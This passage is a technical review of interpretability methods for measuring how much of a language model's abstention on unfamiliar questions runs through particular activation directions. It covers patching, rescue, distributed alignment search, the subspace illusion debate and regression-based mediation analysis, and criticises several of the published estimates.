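Strictly, these are shares of the effect of changing the name, because Che and Li matched questions by type but not by the length or fame of the name. Both models also abstained on about 30% of the known questions, even though these were about familiar entities. The outcome is abstention, so the shares don't measure how much the direction changes the rate of wrong answers.

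### The same entity under two names

A known question and its unknown partner concern different entities. Che and Li avoided this difference in a second test by asking Gemma the same question about the same entity under a common name and a rare one, for example asking for the genre of "Battlefield Play4Free" or of "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the value of the "known" latent.

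If the latent carries the advantage, copying its value from the common-name question into the rare-name question should raise accuracy, but doing so changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). Copying the entire activation at the same layer and token raised accuracy by 10.6 points (interval 7.2 to 14.0). The activation there therefore carries nearly all of the advantage, but the test detected no contribution from the latent.

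Copying the whole state is a useful check on any swap. When copying one direction has no effect, it may be because the layer or token doesn't matter. Here, the whole-state copy rules out that explanation.

The alias result doesn't show that another familiarity direction would have worked. The activation for "Battlefield Play4Free" presumably also identifies the game, which the model needs to retrieve its genre. A signal that only marked the game as familiar could not supply that identity. So the alias result is strong evidence that the latent doesn't account for the gain in accuracy, but weak evidence about its role in abstention.

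### A case with large shares

To check whether the method always produces small shares, Che and Li ran it on a behavior that other researchers had already traced to particular features. The behavior was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model that prefers "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". The candidate was a set of 147 sparse autoencoder features, spread over all six layers, that earlier work had linked to this choice.

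On 232 pairs built from new nouns, the score difference between the singular and plural verbs changed by 7.32 logits from one side of a pair to the other. Installation produced 94.6% of that change, and removal eliminated 95.1%. Random feature sets, matched in size and activation frequency, changed the score difference by only 0.28 to 0.65 logits.

So the method can find large shares in both directions, but this was an easy case. The edits covered many features instead of one direction, and they included the last layer's output at the token from which the model predicts the verb. At that point, the verb preference is calculated from the residual vector by simple arithmetic, so features that capture the relevant part of the vector must have a large effect.

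A closer comparison is Che and Li's edit to a single direction for obeying an instruction to refuse. They set Gemma's projection onto this direction at one token to its average on prompts that told the model to refuse. Refusals rose by 29 points on 100 prompts, with an interval from 18 to 39. Setting one direction at one token to a natural value can therefore have a detectable effect.

### What rescue adds

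In a swap, the researcher writes the projection in by hand, so the result doesn't depend on how earlier layers normally set it. Rescue includes that step. The researcher edits the unknown question at an early layer so that the model abstains less, keeps that edit in place, and at a later layer restores the projection to its unedited value. Then

rescue share = (abstention with both edits − abstention with the early edit only) / (unedited abstention − abstention with the early edit only)

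In Llama, the early edit set the projection onto another direction at layer 12 to its average for known questions. Abstentions on the 400 unknown questions fell from 299 to 249. Restoring the layer-15 projection brought back 13 of the 50 lost abstentions, a rescue share of 0.26, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.40. In Gemma, an early edit at layer 8 reduced abstentions from 86 to 64. Restoration brought back only 2 of the 22 lost abstentions, a share of 0.09.

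The Gemma result is informative because Che and Li had chosen layer 8 partly for its effect on the layer-15 projection. The early edit lowered that projection by 9.2 units on average, but restoring the projection had little effect. Most of the early edit's effect on the reply must therefore not have gone through the layer-15 projection.

Rescue also changes an early part of the network while holding the later projection fixed, a combination that a swap does not create. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that researchers who patch only one place at a time generally can't find out whether that place would have the same effect after an earlier part changed. A direct test needs two runs with the early part changed, one with the later part's original value and one with a replacement. Rescue provides only the run with the original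 value.

Kadu and colleagues ran the full test in GPT-2 small, on a known circuit that completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of a later one by a median of only 2.6% of that effect's typical size. This suggests effects measured one at a time can sometimes stay nearly the same when another component is also changed. However, they call the result exploratory, and the task involves neither missing knowledge nor abstention.

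### The trouble with "use strength"

Che and Li call the installation share the "sufficiency strength". They call the larger of the removal and rescue shares the "use strength", which is 0.26 for Llama and 0.61 for Gemma. They take the larger share because either test alone can miss real use. For example, removal misses a signal that has a backup, but restoring that signal after an early edit has damaged both it and the backup can bring the behavior back. Taking the larger result is a reasonable way to detect whether the model uses a direction at all, but a poor way to measure how much the model uses it.

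One problem is that the two shares have different denominators. In Llama, removal eliminated 12 abstentions and rescue restored 13, but the removal share is 0.07 (12 divided by a total effect of 179 replies) and the rescue share is 0.26 (13 divided by an early edit's effect of 50).

The researcher also chooses the early edit, and the rescue share can change greatly with that choice. In the running example, the model abstains on 20% of known questions and 70% of unknown ones. Installation raises the first rate to 30%, and removal lowers the second to 45%. If the early edit replaces everything about the unknown question with its known partner, abstention falls from 70% to 20%. Restoring the projection is then the same as installing it in the known question, so abstention rises to 30% and the rescue share is 10/50 = 0.20, the same as the installation share.

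Now suppose the early edit affects only the projection. Abstention then falls from 70% to 45%, restoration undoes the whole change, and the rescue share is 25/25 = 1. The model, direction and questions are the same in both cases.

The limiting case of 0.20 also shows that rescue can measure sufficiency. Che and Li modeled rescue on denoising, which tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behavior, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Combining rescue with removal under the name "use" therefore blurs a distinction that the separate tests make clear.

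Finally, taking the larger of two noisy estimates biases the result upward. If both true shares were 0.10 and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.10, the larger estimate would average about 0.16. Trying more early edits would raise that average further. Che and Li also report the two shares separately, with intervals, which are easier to interpret than the maximum.

### Why the token and layer matter

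The two tests of the "unknown" latent already suggest that editing one token captures only part of the latent's effect. The published steering and the high value in the one-token test push the latent equally far at the last token of the name, but steering also edits the tokens after the name. Steering raised abstention by 46.0 points, compared with 12.0 in the one-token test. The two tests used different samples of questions, so the comparison is approximate.

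The refusal direction provides a cleaner comparison on the same 100 prompts. Replacing its projection at one layer and token with the average from prompts that told the model to answer reduced refusals by 6 points, while deleting the direction at every layer and token reduced them by 45 points. Someone who ran only the first edit could easily conclude that the model hardly depends on this direction.

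A likely reason is that attention copies information from the name to later tokens. Once a later token has its own copy, editing the name cannot change that copy. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the name's representation in Llama 3.1 8B at successively later layers to find the earliest one at which the model still answered correctly. On average, the model needed no further processing at the name after layer 4.6.

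By layer 15, later tokens have typically had about ten layers to read a representation that was ready for use. Hochman and colleagues studied recall, not abstention, so we don't know whether a familiarity signal moves as early. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found heads in layers 18 and 20 that retrieve facts from the name, and an edit at layer 15 can still affect what those heads read. The same layer number can be a different stage of the computation in another model.

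The effect of patching also depends on position for other behaviors. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models chose between answering a question and paying to consult an expert, and describing the price as a wait shifted their choice. Copying activations from one version of the prompt to the other reproduced the shift in all three models at the position where the response begins, but in none of them at the number that gave the price.

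Itai and colleagues found that steering for abstention in Qwen3-4B worked mainly in the middle layers, while edits in the early layers often made the text degenerate into repetition. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, found that steering vectors computed in different ways rely on interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. The choice of layer may therefore matter more than how the vector is computed.

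A researcher can repeat the swap at many layers and at every token position that lines up between the two questions. When the names differ in length, only their last tokens line up, but the template words after the name line up one by one. The shares measured at different places can't be added together, because the same signal may pass through several of them and be counted more than once. If the researcher picks the place with the largest share, the final estimate should come from new question pairs.

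### Why the way of writing matters

For a difference of means, the formula above reads and writes along the same line. A sparse autoencoder reads a latent along one direction, w, and writes it along another, d. The edit for a latent is therefore

r′ = r + (z* − p) d / (w·d)

where p is the latent's current reading before the autoencoder applies its activation threshold, and z* is the value the researcher wants. For the "unknown" latent, w·d is about 0.28, so raising the reading by 1 requires adding about 3.5 × d. Most of that push does something other than change the reading, and later layers may respond to it.

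The subject-verb features show how much this can matter. Che and Li wrote the same requested values in two ways. The decoder update adds the features' write directions. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the autoencoder read back almost exactly the requested values.

| Update | Installation share | Removal share | Rescue share |
|---|---|---|---|
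| Decoder | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Encoder-constrained | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The encoder-constrained update matched the requested values thousands of times more closely than the other update, but with it, installation and rescue reproduced less of the behavior. Later layers use the residual stream, not the autoencoder's readings, and the two updates changed that stream differently. For the difference-of-means directions, Che and Li set the projection directly, because writing through the autoencoder would have made the component perpendicular to the direction about three quarters as long as the whole edit.

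Setting an activation's component along v to an exact value can still create an activation that no question produces. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually create such an activation, unless the region of natural activations is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

It is hard to tell whether this has distorted a result. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and looked for edits that gave the expected answer only because of those pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of how far an edited activation is from natural ones detected these edits worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A better test held later units within the ranges they have in ordinary runs and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUC was 0.82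 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges.

But when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Swapping natural projections could produce such a combination. Checking the later units would still catch the more obvious cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their ordinary ranges.

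## Why a direction trained to change the answer can seem to explain more than everything

Che and Li took their directions from activations, then measured how a swap along each one changed the replies. Researchers can instead train a direction so that swapping along it changes the reply. Directions trained this way often have larger effects, sometimes larger than the effect of copying the model's entire state.

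### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the standard way to train such a direction, called distributed alignment search. They illustrate the need for it with a small network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. The network computes two hidden numbers:

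- h1 = 0.94a − 0.34b
- h2 = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network answers "true" if h1 and h2 add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we want to change a from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1. Copying h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". This fails because the value of a is spread over both numbers. Copying the projection onto the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

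In a language model, nobody knows the right direction in advance, so the method learns it:

1. Start with a random direction.
2. Take a pair of inputs and swap their projections onto it.
3. Compute how much probability the edited model gives to the desired answer.
4. Adjust the direction slightly to raise that probability, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then test the direction on new ones.

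The usual score is the fraction of swaps that produce the desired answer. The method can also learn several directions at once, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to learn how many to use.

To apply the method to abstention, a researcher would train the direction so that the model abstains on a known question when that question's projection onto the direction is replaced with the projection from its paired unknown question. This training does not test whether the model ordinarily uses that direction.

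Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out a puzzle in the published results. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues trained a direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B and swapped it at every token of one layer. It scored 109.8% on a scale where 0% is the model's output on one review and 100% is its output on the opposite review. Copying all the activations in that layer scores exactly 100%, because the later layers then receive the same input as they would for the opposite review. The direction is only part of those activations, yet it scored higher. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, directions from distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation and involves no training.

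### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way in which a trained direction can mislead. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x, and only the third number carries x to the output. The table shows the effect of copying parts of the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1.

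| Copied part | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Projection onto (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Projection onto (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| All three numbers | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as swapping the third number, although the direction doesn't include the third number. Of the two numbers it combines, only the first changes with the input and only the second affects the output. The swap adds half of the difference in the first number to the second, which opens a route that the network doesn't otherwise use.

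The installation share requires natural values, but using them does not prevent this. The projection onto (1, 1, 0) takes the value that x = 5 produces, and its installation share is 1, as is the third number's.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task that Kadu and colleagues later used. In this task, the model ends a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the name mentioned only once. They trained a direction inside one MLP so that swapping the activation along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders would make the model choose "John". The MLP has 3,072 internal numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions inside it have no effect on the MLP's output. They also trained a direction in the residual stream just after the same layer.

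| Copied part | Preference for "Mary" removed | Answers switched to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, so a value above 100% means that the model prefers "John" on average.

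Makelov and colleagues found that copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while copying one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed the part of it that does not affect the MLP's output. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test, and it lay close to the direction that later attention heads read. They therefore accept the residual direction as genuine and recommend training directions in the residual stream.

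They also consider a different reading of the MLP result, in which the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out and the swap separates them. They think this is less likely, partly because they still found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They take the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is a correct direction, and apply the test of removing the ignored part. The output depends only on the combination 2 × second + third, so it ignores most of (0, 0, 1) too. The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the correct direction fails the test.

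The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length, as Wu and colleagues do. They note that the original code stretches it back to length 1, and they expect this to weaken its effect further, but stretching restores the full effect, with an output of 5. Stretching also restores the full effect of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0), because the remaining parts of both directions lie along the same line, (0, 2, 1). Without stretching, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. Their criticism of the test therefore holds in this network, since the test doesn't separate good directions from bad ones with or without stretching. It could still be informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

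They also object to the experiments. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They show that the preference measure can be large even when behavior hardly changes. If a swap lowers the probability of "Mary" from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes about half the preference, but the model still answers "Mary". Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three components that each shift the preference this much would together change the answer.

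Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall, for example when a direction makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that many directions could force one known answer, and that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Both groups conclude that the MLP carries little of the information about name order, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the trained direction produced the desired answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

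Researchers still disagree about how to describe an effect that appears only when someone edits the network. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The answer also depends on the choice of units. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the toy network's hidden numbers makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that in a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix numbers from components that do different jobs.

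The comparison with the whole MLP matters more than the label when measuring how much of a model's ordinary behavior runs through a direction. Changing the name order in an unedited run changes the whole MLP activation, and copying that entire change did not move GPT-2 toward "John".

### How a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens and how large the excess can be. Let Δ be the difference between two inputs' activations at one place, and let w be the gradient, which says how much the output changes when each number in the activation rises slightly. A swap along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation by d·Δ along d, and each unit of that movement changes the output by d·w. To first order, meaning that the later layers respond in proportion to the edit:

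- effect of swapping along d = (d·Δ) × (d·w)
- effect of whole-state patching = Δ·w

If a set of directions at right angles to each other covers the whole space, their effects add up to the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output the opposite way. In the toy network, the three swaps change the output by +4, +4 and −4, which add up to the +4 change from copying everything.

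In Tanyel and Ayvaz' own example, the activation changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1).

| Direction | Change in activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

The input changes only the first number, so (1, 0) is the direction of the real difference, and its effect equals the whole effect. The direction (0.92, 0.38) lies halfway between Δ and w and has the largest possible effect. It changes the first number by 0.15 less but raises the second by 0.35, although the second is the same for both inputs. The perpendicular direction moves the second number back by 0.35, so its effect is negative. The extra 0.207 doesn't mean the trained direction represents the difference between the inputs more cleanly.

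If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the only number that the input changes, so whole-state patching has no effect. A swap along the direction halfway between the two axes still has an effect of 0.5, which is Makelov and colleagues' illusion in two dimensions.

The largest possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. If d makes an angle φ with Δ, its effect is proportional to cos φ × cos(θ − φ), which is largest when φ is half of θ. Dividing that maximum by the whole-state effect, which is proportional to cos θ, gives

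maximum ratio = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

| Angle θ | Largest effect of one direction, relative to the whole |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 45° | 1.207 |
| 60° | 1.5 |
| 80° | 3.38 |

The formula also holds for an average over many pairs if they all share one readout direction w, differing only in size. This is nearly true just before the output when every pair contrasts the same two answers, such as "great" and "terrible". Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in such tasks, so a ratio of about 3 is not unusual.

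Under the same condition, the direction of the average change and the readout direction both have a ratio of exactly 1. Only a mixture of the two has a ratio above 1, and there is no reason to expect a difference of means to be such a mixture.

### Changing only the training objective

The usual objective for distributed alignment search rewards a higher probability for the desired answer, even when that exceeds what the model would naturally give. If the model gives "terrible" a probability of 80% on a negative review, a direction that raises it to 99% gets a better training score than one that reproduces the 80%.

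Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this causes the excess, using 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first trained directions in the last residual vector before the output, where patching the whole state produces exactly the total effect. The directions started from the same random values and differed only in their training objective.

| Training objective | Typical effect, as a multiple of the total effect |
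|---|---|
| Raise the probability of the desired answer | 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
| Match each pair's total effect | About 3% away from 1 |
| Match all the next-token probabilities from the other input | 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |

Testing on new questions did not remove the excess. For facts such as a city's language, directions trained with the usual objective still exceeded the total effect on unseen prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could do so. Separate test questions protect against a direction that works only for particular names, but they can't correct a bias that all the questions share.

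Earlier in the network, whole-state patching usually produces only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured its effect at each place. Across six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For one movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 produced 0.09 of the total effect, while the trained direction produced 0.86. Because 0.86 is below 1, someone who saw only that number might take it for an ordinary share.

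At 4,300 places, the trained direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. The median change was 0.04 of the total effect, but one in ten was above 0.43.

Much of the excess inside the network came from attention. Editing along a trained direction can make later tokens attend more to the edited word than copying the whole state does. When the researchers held the attention patterns at their unedited values, 58% of the excess disappeared, compared with 10% of the whole-state effect.

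Training a direction to match the total effect did not remove the excess inside the network, because that target is too high for a place that carries only part of the effect. Training it to match the whole-state effect at the same place removed most of the excess. Across places, the trained direction's effect rose by 0.91 for each unit increase in the whole-state effect, compared with 0.88 for a difference of means, which needs no such training.

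The sentiment direction that scored 109.8% is a weak example of the problem. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with the original code, it scored 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the true score may not exceed 100%. The original code also trained the direction at a single word and then swapped it at every token, so training did not directly optimize the published score.

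The CausalGym result is stronger. The benchmark's code had an error that made it read the wrong tokens in 19 of its 29 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error, the difference of means scored 0.96 to 0.98 times as high as whole-state patching on those tasks in five models, while distributed alignment search scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high.

### What to report for an uncertainty direction

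A study that reports a direction's share should also report the effect of whole-state patching at the same layer and tokens, using the same question pairs and the same measure of behavior. Che and Li did this in their test of common and rare names. Suppose the total effect on abstention is 50 points and installation gives these invented results:

| Copied into the known question | Rise in abstention | Divided by the total effect |
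|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 15 points | 0.30 |
| Projection onto the difference of means | 12 points | 0.24 |
| Projection onto a trained direction | 35 points | 0.70 |

The first row shows that 20 of the trained direction's 35 points go beyond what the unknown question's own activation produces in the same place. Without that row, the trained direction would look like the best explanation of abstention. For removal, the comparison is to copy the known question's whole activation into the unknown question.

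The study should also say whether the researchers fitted the direction to activations or to behavior, and especially whether the training rewarded the effect of the edit. A probe that predicts abstention uses behavior as its label, but it isn't trained to change the reply. Trying many such probes and keeping the one whose swap changes the most replies would bring back some of the same bias. Galeone and colleagues' work is a related case because they rotated a detection direction toward one built from refusal words, and so toward what affects the output, although they steered with the result and didn't swap natural values.

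A direction whose effect is no larger than the whole-state effect isn't necessarily genuine. In the toy network, the effect of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) exactly equals the whole-state effect.

Exceeding the whole-state effect doesn't prove that a direction is spurious either, because two real signals at the same place can oppose each other. Suppose an unknown name raises both an uncertainty signal and a second signal by 1, which changes the output by +2 and −1 respectively. The whole-state effect is then 1, although the uncertainty signal alone has a real effect of 2. To check for this, a researcher needs pairs in which only one signal changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for verb agreement, where the original pairs changed both the noun and whether it was singular or plural. With pairs that changed only the number, the trained direction's effect still exceeded the whole-state effect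 in all 84 cases, so an opposing effect of the noun did not explain the excess.

These experiments used tasks such as verb agreement, sentiment, factual recall and choosing between names, and none measured abstention. The models were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions or chat. The excess could be larger or smaller for abstention because the competing answer changes from question to question, so the pairs may not share one readout direction. In the name task with twenty possible names, even the best single direction just before the output had less than the total effect in every model.

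## Estimating the fraction by regression on measured confidence

Che and Li estimated their shares by writing new projections into a running model. Researchers who study people usually can't set the mediator, so they record it and use regression to estimate how much of an effect passes through it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They reported that 67.1% of the effect of steering passed through the model's confidence in its options, which is different from the share of abstention that runs through a single direction.

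### The product of coefficients

The usual method fits two regressions. With X = 0 for a known question and X = 1 for an unknown one, they are:

- projection = constant + a × X
- abstention = constant + c′ × X + b × projection

Here a is the average difference in projection between the two kinds of question, and b is the change in abstention per unit of projection among questions of the same kind. The indirect effect is a × b and the direct effect is c′. A third regression, of abstention on X alone, gives the total effect, c. When all the regressions are linear, c equals c′ + a × b exactly. The 1986 paper that popularized this method has more than 100,000 citations (Zhang and Ding, 2022, *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*).

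Imai and colleagues proved that a × b equals the causal indirect effect if the relationships are linear, the mediator has the same effect under both treatments, and sequential ignorability rules out hidden confounding.

The running example breaks the second condition. Suppose the projection averages 3.2 on known questions and 8.2 on unknown ones, so a = 5. Installation adds 10 points of abstention and removal subtracts 25, so each unit of projection is worth 2 points on known questions and 5 on unknown ones. If the two groups are the same size and the projection has the same variance within each, a regression with a single b gives the average, 3.5. The indirect effect is then 17.5 points and the share is 0.35, halfway between the installation share of 0.20 and the removal share of 0.50.

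Adding a term h × X × projection to the second regression fixes this. The installation effect is a × b = 5 × 2 = 10 points, and the removal effect is a × (b + h) = 5 × (2 + 3) = 25 points. The projection has to vary within each group, because if every known question had a projection of 3.2 and every unknown one 8.2, the regression couldn't separate b from c′.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

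If a hidden cause affects both the projection and abstention, b is wrong. Sensitivity analysis shows how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

Imai and colleagues use ρ, the correlation between the two regressions' errors. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. A researcher recalculates the indirect effect for other values of ρ and reports the value at which the effect disappears. In the newscast experiment, the estimated effect on tolerance of the Ku Klux Klan through concern for public order disappears at ρ = −0.68. ρ² is the product of the fractions of error variance that the hidden cause explains in the mediator and in the outcome, so the cause would have to explain, for example, 68% of each to eliminate the effect.

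A confounder would also have to push concern for order and tolerance of the Klan in opposite directions to overturn the result. Imai and colleagues expect conservatism to raise both, so ideology would not overturn it.

A study of a projection might report that its indirect effect is 17.5 points and reaches zero at ρ = 0.4, and then compare how strong a hidden cause would have to be with the strength of variables it measured, such as the length of the name. There is no agreed cutoff, but *Lipidomics profiling and circulating triglyceride concentrations in sub-Saharan African individuals* treats values such as 0.5 as relatively robust. In *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, the estimated effects reach zero at about 0.10, so a hidden cause that explains a tenth of the leftover variation in both the mediator and the outcome would be enough to remove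 them. For a yes-or-no outcome such as abstention, the same analysis works with a probit regression, as *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* explains.

Zhang and Ding also allow hidden causes of the treatment, and summarize the result in a "robustness value". A value of 0.2 means that a hidden cause can't overturn the finding if it explains less than 20% of the remaining variation in each of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome.

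The method based on ρ covers only causes that are present before the treatment. Internal signals such as familiarity arise only after the model processes the question, so this kind of sensitivity analysis can't account for them in a study that only records projections in unedited runs.

### Four phases of multiple-choice questions

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned 1,000 questions from the factual test SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options. One question is who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and its wrong options include Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

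In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured what they call calibrated confidence, which is the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that it better matched how often the model was right. To measure verbal confidence, they showed the model its answer in a separate run and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

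Phase 2 repeated the Phase 1 questions and added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered the rest with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 63.7% on all questions in Phase 1. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so some abstentions may have come from doubt about the options rather than a lack of knowledge.

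Confidence from Phase 1 predicted these abstentions better than any alternative. The table gives the pseudo-R² for each predictor alone for GPT-4o. Pseudo-R² measures fit; it is 0 for a useless predictor and approaches 1 for a perfect one.

| Predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 0.106 |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording of the question | 0.017 |
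| How easily Wikipedia search finds relevant text | 0.005 |

A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. But 0.106 is far from 1, so confidence left most of the differences between questions unexplained. Confidence was also measured in a different run of the model, so the measurement can't cause the Phase 2 reply and can only reflect an internal state that arises in both runs.

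Phase 3 was the steering experiment. In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, and the confidence measured in Phase 1 still helped predict it. GPT-4o abstained more than its instructions required. At 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about 46%. The original instructions had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

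### Steering and its two mediators

To find a direction in Gemma 3 27B, the researchers used questions from Phase 2 that the model had answered correctly. They took the average activation on 25 questions where the abstain option was a close competitor and subtracted the average on 25 where it was not. The direction therefore separates narrow correct answers from comfortable ones, rather than questions the model can't answer from those it can.

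They then steered along this direction on 500 other questions. The strength ranged from −2 to +2 units, where one unit was a push 3% as long as the residual stream vector. Abstention was about 28% without steering, 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence. These pushes were far smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues used, but they may still have been large compared with the natural variation along the direction.

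The researchers proposed two ways in which steering might change abstention:

- Confidence redistribution is the change in the probability of the most likely real option minus the change in the probability of the abstain option, both relative to the unsteered run.
- Policy shift is a change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. To measure it, they fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention without steering and another with steering, and took the difference between the curves.

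They used linear regression for the effect of steering on each mediator and logistic regression for abstention, so the effects below are in logits per unit of steering.

| Path from steering to abstention | Calculation | Effect | Divided by 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence redistribution | 0.11 × −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 × 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | | −0.32 | 39% |
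| Sum of the three paths | | −1.09 | |
| Total, from a separate regression | | −0.82 | |

The total effect agrees with the raw results. The two extremes are four units apart, and 4 × 0.82 is about 3.3 logits, which is the difference between 66.5% and 7.0%. However, the sum of the effects along the paths is a third larger than the total effect.

### Why the paths add up to more than the total

A treatment's coefficient in a logistic regression depends on which other variables are included, even if they are unrelated to the treatment. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Suppose that steering adds 2 logits in favor of abstaining on every question, and that half the questions are obscure, which adds another 4 logits with or without steering.

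| Questions | Not steered | Steered | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% | 27% | 2 |
| Obscure | 73% | 95% | 2 |
| All | 39% | 61% | 0.9 |

Steering has a coefficient of 2 in a regression that includes obscurity and 0.9 in one that leaves it out. Steering doesn't make a question more obscure, so none of its effect passes through obscurity. Yet subtracting the direct effect (2) from the total effect (0.9) would give an indirect effect of −1.1 logits. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator and a Binary Outcome* (Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues, 2021) warns that this subtraction can suggest an indirect effect where none exists, and recommends the product a × b for yes-or-no outcomes.

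Kumaran and colleagues did use the product, but they divided it by a total from a regression without the mediators. Leaving out strong predictors of abstention shrinks the coefficient on steering, which probably explains why the total is 0.82 and not 1.09. They acknowledge that the effects don't sum exactly to the total because of the logit scale, but say that "relative contributions remain interpretable". That is reasonable for comparing the three paths with one another, since they come from the same logistic regression, but it doesn't justify the 67.1%, whose numerator and denominator come from different regressions.

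Three common formulas for the proportion mediated agree in linear models but not here:

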